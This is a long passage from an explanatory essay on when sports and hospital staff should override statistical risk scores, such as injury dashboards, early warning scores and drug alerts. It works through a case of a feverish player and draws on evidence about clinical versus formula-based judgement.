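The first three rows are upward overrides, which raise the estimate of a player's risk above the score, and the last two are downward overrides, which lower it. To cancel a flag at 30%, a doctor needs a fact that cuts the odds by about three-quarters, and it is hard to think of many such facts.

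Nobody at a club knows these multipliers precisely, but the break-even figure is still useful because it replaces the vague question of whether to trust the score with a narrower one. For the winger, the physiotherapist has to ask whether players who get hurt in the next week are more than twice as likely to show this sign as players who don't. The answer is surely yes for a swollen ankle and probably no for a yawn in the team meeting. A rumour that he was out until four in the morning is weaker evidence than knowing that he was, because such rumours also spread about players who stayed in. If the answer is close to the break-even figure, the rule doesn't give a clear decision, but the decision also matters less, because a player at 9% and a player at 11% have almost the same risk.

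The calculation also assumes the score is calibrated. If the winger's 5% should have been 8%, a multiplier of 1.5 would have been enough.

### Counting a fact only once

The multiplier has to measure what a fact adds to the information already in the model. Suppose a hamstring strain last season multiplies a player's odds of injury by 2.5, and the winger had one. His score would have been about 2% without the strain, but the model includes injury history, so his score is 5%. A physiotherapist who sees the 5%, remembers the strain and multiplies the odds by 2.5 again will get nearly 12% and rest him, even though the score already accounts for the strain.

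A fact can also overlap with the inputs without being one of them. The physiotherapist may notice that the winger is moving stiffly, but if he rated his soreness at eight out of ten that morning, the score already reflects much of that stiffness. She should count only what the stiffness adds to the rating. The same goes for extra detail about a known fact. If the model records only whether a player has had a hamstring strain, and the doctor knows from a scan that this one damaged the tendon, only the tendon damage is new information.

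Staff can apply the rule only if they know what goes into the score. A club should therefore insist on a list of inputs from any company that sells it a model, and put the list where staff can see it when they override a score. If a physiotherapist thinks the model has the right inputs but gives one of them too little weight, she has a reason to ask for a review of the model, but not a broken-leg case for setting the score aside.

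### Five valid grounds

The odds rule is best suited to cases where the model is missing a fact. Suppose a defender twisted his ankle while playing with his children. The doctor can see the swelling, but the dashboard has no field for it. The score is still a fair estimate of the defender's risk before the accident, so the doctor can start from it and adjust. The same applies to an illness that began overnight.

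The four other valid grounds cast doubt on the starting point. One is a wrong or missing input. A striker comes back from ten days with her national team, which has sent the club no training data. The software fills the gap with zeros, so her recent load looks very light and her score is 3%. If the club can get the real figures, somebody should enter them, and no override is needed. If it can't, the doctor should suspend the score until enough new data arrive.

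A score may also be unreliable because the person is unlike those the model was built on. Xu and colleagues built their injury model on 300 male professional footballers, so a club using it for a women's team or for 15-year-olds in its academy would have no direct evidence that the scores applied to those players. Some hospital scores have explicit limits. RCGP's *NEWS2 score for assessing the patient at risk of deterioration*, a guide from Britain's professional body for family doctors, describes the National Early Warning Score as designed for non-pregnant adults aged 16 or over. The score can also be inaccurate for some people within those limits. *One Score Fits All?*, a review of early warning scores in older patients, cites a Danish study in which it underestimated the risk of death in people over 80.

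The early warning score can overstate the risk to endurance athletes because it gives a pulse of 40 or below the maximum three points. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) calls for hourly monitoring and a review by the medical team when any one measurement scores three points. A professional cyclist in hospital with a broken collarbone may normally have a resting pulse of 38. The doctor who reviews her has a good reason to discount those three points if someone knows her usual pulse and she has no other signs of illness.

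This ground is easy to abuse because every athlete differs from every other in some way. Meehl answered the claim that statistics do not apply to a unique individual by pointing out that a patient facing an operation still wants to know how many people die of it. A doctor who relies on this ground should be able to name the difference and explain why it would change the risk. She should also have a better estimate to replace the score, because a model that loses some accuracy in a new group may still do better than she would without it.

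A change in equipment, playing surface or training can make a model's scores unreliable for the whole squad. Suppose a club replaces its GPS units with another manufacturer's, and the new units count more accelerations for the same running. Everyone's recorded load jumps, and half the squad is flagged amber on the first morning. Palermi and colleagues note that differences between wearable platforms make injury models harder to reproduce. A move to an artificial pitch, or a new coach who doubles the sprinting, could also change how the inputs relate to injuries. Because these changes affect every player, the club should suspend the model for the whole squad until somebody has checked it against new data, rather than override the flags one at a time.

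Finally, a score may estimate something other than what staff need to know. The midfielder's 12% estimates her chance of injury in the coming week. If she clashes heads with an opponent, it is no guide to whether she has concussion, and a green tile would be no reassurance. It is also a poor guide to whether the club should offer her a three-year contract. Palermi and colleagues warn that clubs may misuse risk scores in team selection and contract decisions. The odds rule does not apply in these cases, because the score is the probability of a different event.

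If the doctor sets aside an amber flag because the GPS data are useless, she has no new evidence that the player is safe. Her best starting point is then the base rate, which was 4% a week in the squad described earlier, adjusted for what she knows about the player. A hamstring strain last season now counts in full, because the base rate doesn't account for any one player's history.

### Concern without a fact behind it

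A physiotherapist may say that a player "doesn't look right" but be unable to explain why. By Meehl's standard this is a poor reason to set a score aside, since nobody else can check it and its link to injury is uncertain. Hospitals have nevertheless built this kind of concern into their warning systems. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, analysed 22 articles on the subject. They note that early-warning tools often include nurse worry as a criterion, and that nurses use it to call for help when other signs do not show that a patient is getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians' scheme also lets the nurse decide whether to monitor more often or call someone when a patient's total score is between one and four.

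In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) measured how well a nurse's worry predicts a transfer to intensive care. Nurses on four wards of an American teaching hospital rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and again whenever it changed. The researchers collected ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts. The average risk of a transfer was 0.15% per patient-day. The risk was 2.6% for patients rated 3 or 4 (likelihood ratio 17.8) and 5.8% for patients rated 4 (likelihood ratio 40.4).

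There are good reasons not to use the multiplier of 17.8 to override a low score, even though it is large enough to override any of those in the table above. Nurses know their patients' pulse and breathing rate, so a score based on those measurements already accounts for some of what worries them. Romero-Brufau and colleagues did not estimate how much worry adds to such a score. Worry can also help cause the outcome. When a nurse's rating rose to 3 or 4 during a shift, the nurse almost always called a doctor or another clinician, and some patients may have gone to intensive care partly because of that call.

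The study partly addresses this second problem. Reviewers who had not seen the ratings examined 492 episodes that nurses had identified as possible deterioration and confirmed 380 of them (77%). They confirmed 68% of the episodes identified by nurses in their first year and 79% of those identified by more experienced nurses. These figures come from one hospital, which selects its nurses carefully.

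A worried nurse has often noticed something she could name if asked. The systematic review *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* grouped 37 signs and symptoms behind nurses' worry under ten headings, and found that nurses often reported worrying before any vital sign had changed. Its evidence came from retrospective studies, in which people may remember being more worried than they were. Still, when someone says "he doesn't look right", a colleague should first ask what looks wrong. If the answer is that he is favouring one leg, the physiotherapist has a fact missing from the score and can apply the odds rule.

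*How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score*, a Danish fieldwork study, cites an earlier finding that neither nurses' judgement nor the score is enough on its own to identify patients who are getting worse. One way to combine the two is to let staff adjust the score after assessing the patient. Nielsen, Schultz and colleagues (2020) set out the plan for a Danish randomised trial of this approach in *Adjusting Early Warning Score by clinical assessment*.

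England has taken a different approach, which leaves the score unchanged but gives people who are worried about a patient a second way to get a review. Martha Mills was 13 when she died in 2021 after developing sepsis in hospital. Staff had not responded to her family's concerns, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if they had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, patients and relatives can ask for a rapid review if they think the patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. Staff can also ask a different team for a review. NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) reports 19,177 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, and says that emergency departments will adopt the rule by March 2028.

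NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Between June 2025 and March 2026, hospitals recorded an early warning score before 2,255 of the calls that concerned acute deterioration. In 1,816 of these cases (81%), the score would not have triggered a review. Of those 1,816 calls, 14% led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and another 55% led to some other change in treatment.

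These figures are good evidence that concern can identify patients who need more treatment but whom the score does not flag. They do not show that the score misses 81% of such patients, because people use the rule when they think nobody is responding, and staff had probably already responded to most patients with high scores. NHS England also cautions that it did not publish the data to compare ways of escalating care. The figures include only patients about whom someone called, so they can't provide a multiplier for the odds rule.

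Most calls concerned something other than acute deterioration, which accounted for 60% of staff calls, 29% of calls from families and 20% of calls from patients over the whole period from September 2024. Fewer than one call in five led to a transfer or a change of treatment for deterioration, although many of the others uncovered problems such as delayed medication or poor communication. A hospital can tolerate that rate because a review does little harm compared with a missed case of sepsis, and because calls are rare. There were 1,180 in March 2026, while English hospitals admit about 1.5 million patients a month.

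Sports clubs have no comparable figures, and a physiotherapist's intuition may be less accurate than a nurse's. Romero-Brufau and colleagues attribute nurses' skill partly to rapid, consistent feedback, since a nurse often learns within hours whether a worry was justified. A physiotherapist who rests a player on a hunch never finds out whether the player would have been injured.

Only the modest response carries over from the hospital model. Concern about an unflagged player is enough to justify a ten-minute examination before training. If the examination finds something, the physiotherapist has a fact that justifies setting the score aside. If it finds nothing, the score stands for the day and she can examine him again tomorrow. None of the hospital evidence supports clearing a flagged player because he seems fine.

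### The match, the athlete's wish and dislike of the result

A coach who wants to play a flagged midfielder in a cup final may dispute her predicted 12% injury risk, or may accept the figure and think the match is worth the risk. Evidence can settle a dispute about the figure, at least over many cases, by showing whether injuries happen at the predicted rate. No injury model can determine how much risk to accept, because that depends on what people value and on who will bear the consequences. Palermi and colleagues include risk tolerance among the things that make return-to-play decisions difficult.

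Setting any threshold already involves a judgement of this kind. Rest is worthwhile when the odds of injury exceed the ratio of the harm from resting a player who would have been fine to the benefit of resting one who would have been hurt. At a threshold of 10% the odds are one to nine, so the club is in effect willing to rest nine players needlessly to protect one.

If leaving a player out does three times as much harm in a cup final as in an ordinary league match, and the benefit of resting her stays the same, the break-even odds rise to one to three, or a probability of 25%. A player whose risk is 17% should rest before the league match but could reasonably play in the final. The importance of the final doesn't lower her risk and may raise it, since players tend to run harder in a final.

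The importance of a match can justify departing from the recommended action, but never replacing the score. Leaving this exception open-ended is dangerous because a coach can argue that almost any match is important, and because the club shares in the benefits of a win while the player suffers any injury. A club can limit abuse by deciding which matches justify a higher threshold, and what that threshold is, before the season starts, when nobody knows who will be flagged.

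An athlete's view can be evidence or a preference, and staff need to treat the two separately. "My hamstring feels tight" is evidence about the hamstring. Martha's Rule requires staff to ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. When a patient's answer was the reason for a call about acute deterioration, 80% of the calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment. Many clubs ask athletes a similar question every morning, but the answer usually goes into the model, so staff should not count it again.

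A player's wish to play doesn't change her probability of injury, but it does matter in deciding how much risk to accept. It deserves more weight than the coach's preference because the injury would be hers, but only if she knows the risk and is free to say no. A player whose contract is about to expire may ask to play at almost any risk, and a player with suspected concussion may be unable to judge the risk. A player's wish also can't settle questions that affect other people, such as whether she trains with the squad while infectious. A wish to rest raises fewer of these problems because unnecessary rest usually harms her less than an injury would.

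Disliking a score is not a valid reason to set it aside. The coach may find it absurd that his fittest player is rated amber, or may be tired of seeing amber tiles. Surprise is a fair reason to check for a faulty input or a missing fact, and sometimes the check will find one. If it doesn't, the score stands.

Even honest checks for data errors can distort the results if people make them only when they dislike a score. Suppose GPS faults push as many scores up as down, and the coach asks for a data check whenever a key player is flagged. The checks will remove errors that caused false warnings but miss those that caused false reassurance. Each correction will be justified, but the dashboard will understate the squad's risk. A club can avoid this by having the sports scientist check everyone's data before the colours appear, or by checking a few green players for every amber one.

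## Illness as a worked case

A fever can give a team doctor three valid grounds for an override at once. The injury model may have no input for illness, its developers probably had few weeks of data from feverish players, and an injury score doesn't estimate whether exercise is safe for someone with an infection, which is what the doctor most needs to know. Respiratory infections are also common. *International Olympic Committee (IOC) consensus statement on acute respiratory illness in athletes* (Schwellnus, Adami and colleagues, 2022) gives a rate of 4.2 acute respiratory infections per 1,000 days for elite athletes. At that rate, a squad of 25 would have about 29 infections in a 40-week season, compared with the 40 injuries in the earlier example.

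### What a fever does to the inputs

Suppose a full-back wakes on Monday with a temperature of 38.7°C. His wearable will probably show a faster resting heart rate and lower heart-rate variability than usual. *What Is behind Changes in Resting Heart Rate and Heart Rate Variability?* (Altini and Plews, 2021) analysed morning measurements from 28,175 phone app users, who also reported when they were sick. On sick days, resting heart rate was on average 6% higher and variability 10% lower. The users' mean heart rate was 57 beats a minute, so the rise was only three or four beats.

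A fever can have a much larger effect. Hottenrott, Gronwald and colleagues (2021), in *Utilizing Heart Rate Variability for Coaching Athletes During and After Viral Infection*, followed a single elite marathon runner who measured himself every morning before, during and after a six-day infection. His average heart rate lying down rose from 55.5 to 66.0 beats per minute, and his heart rate variability standing up fell from 20.8 to 4.2 milliseconds. His variability lying down also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance, so a club that measures players only lying down may miss part of the effect.

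Injury and readiness models usually treat a fast resting heart rate and low heart rate variability as signs of poor recovery, so both tend to raise the full-back's injury score. The evidence on sleep and wellness is mostly clinical description rather than measured changes in scores. Schwellnus and colleagues note that a blocked nose can disrupt sleep, and list fatigue, malaise and aching muscles among the symptoms of more severe infections. The full-back will therefore report poor sleep and wellness on his morning questionnaire, and the software may treat the ache of a fever as soreness from training. If he spends eleven hours in bed, a sleep tracker that gives credit for duration could partly offset this.

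Training load moves the score the other way. On Monday his load for the past week is still normal, but it falls with each day he spends in bed, and most models associate a lower load with a lower risk. If he trains anyway, the software may overstate his load. He normally rates an hour's jog as three out of ten for effort, which the software records as 180 units. With a fever he might rate the same jog as six, and the software would record 360.

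By the following Monday the fever has gone and he has rested for a week. Altini and Plews found that heart rate was slightly lower and heart rate variability slightly higher after rest days. In the ten days after his illness, the marathon runner's heart rate lying down averaged 52.1 beats per minute, lower than before he fell ill, and his variability was higher. Both differences could be due to chance.

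| Input | During the fever | After a week's rest |
|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate | Faster; raises the injury score | Normal or slightly slower; lowers it |
| Heart-rate variability | Lower; raises the score | Normal or slightly higher; lowers it |
| Sleep | More broken, perhaps longer; mostly raises the score | Often better; lowers it |
| Wellness answers | Worse; raise the score | Better; lower it |
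| Training load | Falls daily; usually lowers the score | Still low; usually lowers it |

While a player is ill, his injury risk score could rise or fall, depending on how much weight the model gives to load. Even a high score could lead to the wrong action, because an amber injury flag typically means less sprinting, and a coach might therefore let a feverish player jog with the squad. After seven days without training, every input lowers his score, so his dashboard tile may be one of the greenest in the squad.

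Missing data can hide the fever altogether. A sick player may leave his wearable on the charger, and developers often fill such gaps automatically. *Multimodal Injury Risk Prediction in Tennis* (Erramuspe Alvarez, Polasa and colleagues, 2026), for example, replaced missing resting heart rates with the mean or median. With that method, the model would receive a typical heart rate for the full-back's worst morning.

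### The workload ratio after a sick week

The full-back normally does 2,000 units of training a week. After three normal weeks, he catches a fever and does only 200. His four-week average falls to 1,550, and his workload ratio (the latest week divided by that average) is 200 ÷ 1,550, or 0.13. If he goes straight back to 2,000 units the next week, the average is still 1,550 and the ratio is 1.29, just inside the range of 0.8 to 1.3 often called safe. A week's holiday with one light session of 200 units would give the same two ratios.

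A gradual return looks worse on this measure than an abrupt one:

| Week | Load if he goes straight back | Ratio | Load if he returns gradually | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick week | 200 | 0.13 | 200 | 0.13 |
| First week back | 2,000 | 1.29 | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| Second week back | 2,000 | 1.29 | 1,500 | 1.28 |
| Third week back | 2,000 | 1.29 | 2,000 | 1.70 |
| Fourth week back | 2,000 | 1.00 | 2,000 | 1.23 |

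A dashboard that flags ratios above 1.5 would not flag him if he went straight back to full training, but it would if he built up over three weeks and then reached his normal load. The 1.70 reflects a real change, because he has trained less over the past month and 2,000 units is now a bigger step up. But it would be perverse to conclude that he should have returned to full training in the first week, straight after a fever.

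Deleting the sick week from the calculation doesn't solve the problem. If he then went straight back to his usual load, the three remaining weeks would average 2,000 and his ratio would be 1.00, the same as if he had trained normally throughout.

### A readiness score after an ankle sprain

In one tennis study, an athlete's readiness score improved after the athlete had to rest. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Injury Risk and Performance Prediction in Tennis Using Weighted Ensemble Learning*, tested the score on nine college players in the United States. It runs from 0 to 100 and combines estimates of wellness, injury risk and physical capability. A score above 80 is supposed to mean good condition and a low risk of injury, and a score below 60 a high risk.

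One player sprained an ankle on 11 April 2024, when their score was about 60. The score then rose steadily to 95. Qu and colleagues attribute the rise to less physical strain, more rest and a lower predicted risk of injury, and they see it as evidence that the system tracks recovery.

The published details are not enough to show that the system rated an injured player as ready for competition. The plot of the scores is dated April 2024, which suggests that the rise took less than three weeks, but a mild sprain can heal in that time. Qu and colleagues do not say on which day the score reached 95 or when the player returned to matches.

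The inputs don't include whether a player is injured or unavailable. The sprain could still have affected the score indirectly, because players answered daily questions about pain and discomfort and took a jump test every week or two. In the formula that Erramuspe Alvarez and colleagues published for an earlier version of the system, jump results make up 35% of physical capability. If the weights stayed the same, a readiness score of 95 requires a physical capability of at least 86 out of 100, which in turn requires jump results that average nearly 60 even if everything else is perfect. So either the player could jump reasonably well by then, or the system was using a jump result from before the sprain.

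The case therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that rest raised the score and the system had no rule to hold it down if the ankle was still unsound. The same could happen to the full-back in the week after his fever, when his heart rate is back to normal and his load is still low. The scale is also at an early stage. The system divides each score by a number between 1.0 and 1.6, depending on playing style, so a defensive player in perfect condition can't score more than 62.5.

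### When an ill athlete can train

The best-known rule for athletes with a respiratory infection is the "neck check", described in the University of Pretoria's *Medical guidance for athletes returning to sport after an acute respiratory illness* (2021). Traditionally, athletes whose symptoms were all above the neck, such as a sore throat or runny nose, could try a short, easy session and continue if they felt well. Those with symptoms below the neck, which in this rule include fever, aching muscles and a cough, were told to rest until the symptoms had gone.

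Schwellnus and colleagues trace the rule to expert opinion and found little research to support any method of deciding when athletes should return. The part of the rule that permits exercise has some experimental support. *Respiratory Viral Infections in Athletes* describes a study in which researchers infected young adults with a common cold virus and had them do ten days of moderate exercise. Their colds were neither longer nor more severe than those of a comparison group. The study does not show whether hard training or exercise with a fever is safe, and researchers could not easily test either in the same way without putting people at risk.

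The main reason for caution is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that can follow a viral infection. Kim (2025), in an American statement on heart conditions in competitive athletes, warns that vigorous exercise while the heart is inflamed can trigger dangerous heart rhythms. In a German register of 349 sports-related cardiac arrests described in *Respiratory Viral Infections in Athletes*, 13 people (3.7%) had myocarditis, most of them after a recent respiratory infection. In an American series of 1,049 sudden cardiac deaths in athletes, the share was similar, at 3.9%.

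These percentages are shares of people whose hearts had already stopped, not the chance that a player with flu will have a cardiac arrest, which is very small. Schwellnus and colleagues report that larger studies found inflammation of the heart or the sac around it in no more than about 3% of athletes after Covid-19. A few days' rest is still worthwhile to avoid a rare death. The case for testing everyone's heart is much weaker, and Kim considers cardiac tests unnecessary after a viral infection if the athlete has no heart or lung symptoms.

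Hottenrott and colleagues cite older guidance against training with a temperature above 38°C or a resting heart rate more than ten beats per minute above normal. The full-back meets the temperature criterion, regardless of his heart rate. The heart rate criterion would miss many milder illnesses, since the average increase among the app users was less than five beats per minute.

The Olympic committee's guidance replaces the neck check with four steps. Staff or the athlete use the symptoms to judge how severe the infection is, then assess the risk to health, see how the athlete responds to exercise, and consider how much risk is acceptable. An athlete with a mild infection can do much of this without a doctor. Each day he goes through a checklist of symptoms and, if he has none of them, exercises for 10 to 20 minutes at 60% to 70% of his usual intensity. He watches for chest pain, breathlessness,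 palpitations, dizziness and unusual fatigue during the session and for 24 hours afterwards. If he notices any of these, he stops and sees a doctor. If not, he can train longer and harder, repeating the checks after every session.

A doctor or other health professional should manage an athlete's return after a moderate or severe infection. After a severe infection, Schwellnus and colleagues recommend a full examination and a supervised exercise test with an electrocardiogram. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their severity categories or the return procedure as a whole.

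Some clinics have used a fixed timetable instead. *Short and mid‐term characteristics of COVID‐19 disease course in athletes* describes a sports medicine centre that advised athletes to exercise at about 60% of their estimated maximum heart rate in the first week back and 80% in the second, and to build towards full training from the third. At follow-up, 23% reported symptoms on resuming training. A timetable is easy to put on a dashboard, but with symptoms this common, staff should also check that a player has coped with one stage before moving him to the next.

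If doctors diagnose myocarditis, the absence is much longer. Earlier recommendations kept athletes out of competition for three to six months, but Kim says that period was based solely on expert opinion. After Covid-19, scans have shown the inflammation resolving within four to six weeks in some athletes. Kim therefore allows an earlier return if the inflammation has gone, the heart pumps normally, and the athlete has no symptoms or exercise-induced rhythm disturbances. The European Society of Cardiology (2025) also aims to help patients return to exercise sooner, often after additional tests.

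Most illnesses are far less disruptive. In the studies that Schwellnus and colleagues reviewed, only about 20% of acute respiratory illnesses kept an athlete out of training or competition for more than one day. Symptoms lasted seven days on average, so many athletes evidently train with a cold. A dashboard that barred every player with a runny nose for a week would go well beyond current medical advice, and its users would soon learn not to report one.

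### An illness status that suspends the score

A club can handle this with a separate illness status on the dashboard. When the full-back reports his fever on Monday, the doctor sets the status and the player's tile turns grey. The coach can see that he is unavailable and when the doctor will next review him, but not the diagnosis. The software can keep calculating his score for later analysis, as long as the score is marked as suspended and nobody uses it to plan his training.

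An illness status should suspend the score rather than lower the player's readiness by a fixed amount. If the tennis system deducted 30 points for illness, a player who had rested enough to reach 95 would still score 65, which the system classes as standard condition. A larger deduction would have the same flaw, because good readings elsewhere could always offset part of it.

The doctor also needs to decide separately whether a player can exercise and whether they can be around teammates, because a player may be well enough to exercise but still infectious. Schwellnus and colleagues report that respiratory viruses infect 20% to 50% of susceptible people in an exposed household, and they compare a team's shared meals and locker rooms to family life. Transmission is most likely in the first three or four days. A player with a mild cold might ride an exercise bike at home on Tuesday but stay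 away from the training ground until Thursday.

The review date depends on the illness. For a mild cold, the next morning is reasonable, since the guidance calls for a daily checklist. For a fever, the doctor might set a formal review after two or three days, when symptoms usually peak, and stay in touch with the player until then. If the date passes without a review, the tile should show that the review is overdue and stay grey, because a week of rest will probably have turned the score green whether or not the player has recovered.

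While the full-back returns to training, a plan replaces the score. If his temperature is normal on Thursday and his symptoms have gone by Saturday, the doctor can examine him and let him try 15 minutes of easy cycling. If he still has no symptoms on Sunday, he can start the first week of the gradual return at about 1,000 units. The dashboard should show the stage he has reached and the most he may do that day, which is more useful to the coach than a grey tile.

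Clearing the player to train and restoring his score are separate decisions. He may be fit for full training while the workload ratio is still distorted, as it would be in his third week back. A named clinician should decide when the illness is over and restore the score after the sports scientist has confirmed which inputs are usable again. The workload ratio should stay suspended until the sick week drops out of the four-week average. If the ratio is also an input to the injury model, the club should ask the supplier whether the score makes sense without it.

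### Keeping sick days out of the baseline

Dashboards often compare a reading with the player's own recent average. Suppose the full-back's resting heart rate is normally 55 and was 66 on each of six sick days. If the baseline is a 14-day average that includes those six days, it rises to about 60. A flag set at five beats above the baseline would then trigger at about 65 instead of 60. A reading of 63, which might mean he was getting ill again, would not trigger a warning.

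The club should therefore mark sick days and leave those days' heart-rate, sleep and wellness readings out of the baseline, but keep the original readings on file. It should also mark the first days after an illness, since a week of rest can make the readings look unusually good. There is no obvious reason to exclude readings for months. *Comparative Analysis of Heart Rate Variability and Arterial Stiffness* found no significant difference in heart rate or its variability between elite male athletes who had previously had Covid-19 and those who had not.

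The training load, by contrast, should stay in the full-back's history, with a note of why it was low. The 200 units were all the training he did that week, and removing them would overstate how well prepared he is.

Analysts also need the marks when they refit the injury model. A player who is ill in bed has almost no chance of straining a hamstring, even if his resting heart rate is high. If the new data include many such weeks, the model may associate a high resting heart rate with a low risk of injury, and then underestimate the risk for a player who trains with the early signs of an infection. The analyst should leave out weeks in which a player was too ill to train, or at least account for how little he was exposed to injury.

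### False reports, hidden symptoms and false alarms

An illness status can be misused because it takes a player out of training without much argument. A coach who wants to rest a fit striker before a cup match may call her ill rather than explain the decision to her or the press. The false entry would remove valid readings from her baseline and add an illness she never had to her medical record. The simplest safeguard is a separate status, "rested by choice", that needs no medical reason, so the coach has less to gain from asking the doctor to lie.

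Players can also report symptoms they don't have, and the doctor often can't disprove them, even with laboratory tests. Schwellnus and colleagues cite early Australian studies that found a virus in only a third of athletes with respiratory symptoms, and later Finnish studies that found one in 77%. A negative test therefore doesn't prove that a player is pretending, and a club that required a positive test to excuse players from training would force many sick players to train.

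Hidden symptoms are the more dangerous source of error, and athletes have strong reasons to hide them. In one study cited by Schwellnus and colleagues, athletes who completed more than 80% of their planned training weeks were seven times as likely to succeed. An athlete may well conclude that a few missed days will ruin a season, though the association doesn't prove this. A player competing for a place has a more immediate reason to say nothing. Anti-inflammatory drugs can also mask symptoms, so the doctor should ask what a player has taken before being reassured by a normal temperature.

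An athlete who wants to play may not answer the Olympic committee's self-administered checks honestly. A club can make honesty easier by reviewing mild illnesses the next morning, so that reporting a cold does not automatically mean missing the weekend's match. It should also let players report symptoms directly to the medical staff instead of through a questionnaire that the coach reads.

A player can't easily hide changes in his heart rate from a wearable, but those changes are not specific to illness. In Altini and Plews's data, heavy drinking was followed by a 6% rise in resting heart rate and a 12% fall in heart rate variability, almost the same as on sick days. Hard training and the menstrual cycle caused smaller changes in both. A player with a hangover might not correct a dashboard that attributes the changes to illness.

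Even a fairly accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 80% of new infections on the first morning and wrongly flags 5% of other mornings. With 4.2 new infections per 1,000 athlete-days, only about 6% of its alerts would be right. A squad of 25 would have more than one false alarm a day and a correct alert about every 12 days.

Early warning is still possible in principle. The marathon runner's variability on standing began to fall before he felt ill, and Hottenrott and colleagues suggest that he might have done better to stop training two or three days earlier. But they knew about the infection when they examined the readings, and a single case can't show how often a similar fall happens without illness following. An alert from a wearable is a good reason to take a player's temperature and ask how he feels, but neither an alert nor a normal reading should change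 his illness status by itself.

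## How well people choose when to override

A team doctor who suspends a feverish player's score has information that the model doesn't use and can explain why it matters. Staff also override scores for much weaker reasons, and they sometimes follow a score when they have the evidence to reject it. Nobody appears to have measured how often either happens in sport. Lindskog and colleagues found only one prevention study. It recorded how much French athletes used their injury estimates, but not whether those who disregarded an estimate had good reason to.

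The evidence therefore comes from hospitals, bail courts and a child-protection agency, where researchers could compare people's choices with a formula, an expert reviewer or a known answer. Many of the tools used there have been tested more than injury models, so overriding them is probably more likely to be a mistake than overriding one at a club.

### Clinicians compared with formulas

The statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in all of the about 20 studies that Meehl's 1954 book drew on, according to Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Their own review, mentioned earlier, covered 136 studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found a modest advantage for formulas, which were about 10% more accurate on average.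 Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally.

Most of these studies compared a clinician working alone with a formula working alone, but a physiotherapist with a dashboard sees the score before deciding whether to override it. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes an experiment closer to this situation, in which clinicians used intelligence-test results to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction. A formula was right in 83% of new cases. Using the same results, inexperienced clinicians were right in 63% and experienced ones in 58%. When the clinicians also saw the formula's answer, the inexperienced ones were right in 68% and the experienced ones in 75%.

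Both groups did better when they saw the formula, but they would have done better still by copying it. By departing from it, the experienced clinicians got a net eight fewer answers right per 100 cases. However, they had no information that the formula lacked. The experiment is therefore good evidence against overriding a tested formula just because one would weigh the same facts differently, but it is little evidence about whether a doctor should override a formula after finding something it doesn't include, such as a swollen ankle.

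### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about possible drug interactions, doses that look wrong and patients' recorded allergies. Doctors override most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of warnings.

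A high override rate does not by itself mean that doctors choose badly. If nine alerts in ten are irrelevant, a doctor who overrides 90% of them could be right every time. Many of the studies therefore had pharmacists or doctors check the patients' charts and judge whether each override was appropriate. The share they approved ranged from 29% to 100%, and it depended heavily on the kind of alert:

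| Alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 63% to 100% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Kidney function | 27% to 88% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0% to 95% |
| Drug unsuitable for an older patient | 14% to 57% |

On the whole, people chose best when overriding allergy alerts. One common reason was that the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction, a fact that can be checked and that bears directly on the warning. This fits Meehl's view that people do better when they depart from a rule because of a clear-cut fact, although the studies were not designed to test it. Another common reason was "will monitor", which is a promise, so an override made for that reason depends on how well the patient is then monitored.

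The wide ranges partly reflect the reviewers' standards. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined warnings about drug interactions in American primary care from 2009 to 2011. The researchers picked eight overrides at random from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and judged 68% of the 496 to be appropriate. Of the 158 they rejected, more than a quarter had put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure. Another study in Poly and colleagues' review covered interaction warnings for outpatients over the same three years, and its reviewers approved only 12% of overrides. The two studies may have covered different warnings as well as used different criteria. Pairs of reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, which shows that they applied the criteria in the same way but doesn't show that the criteria were right.

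Harm to patients is a better test, but it is much rarer. Five of the 23 studies looked for adverse drug events, and all five found more after inappropriate overrides. CRICO, which insures Harvard's teaching hospitals against malpractice claims, summarises an intensive care study in which inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes an earlier study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care that identified only seven adverse drug events. Most inappropriate overrides evidently do no harm, so a doctor can make many before a patient is harmed.

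*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can also turn overriding into a habit, so that a doctor dismisses the occasional true alert along with the rest. A physiotherapist could easily acquire the same habit with the squad in the earlier example, which had seven false flags for every true one. Injury flags differ from drug alerts, however, because they report a probability rather than apply a fixed rule to a prescription. A reviewer can often establish from the chart that a drug alert was irrelevant, but not that a 12% risk of injury was wrong.

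### Judges who depart from a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most careful attempt to measure whether overrides improve decisions. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. Bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law, these judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime.

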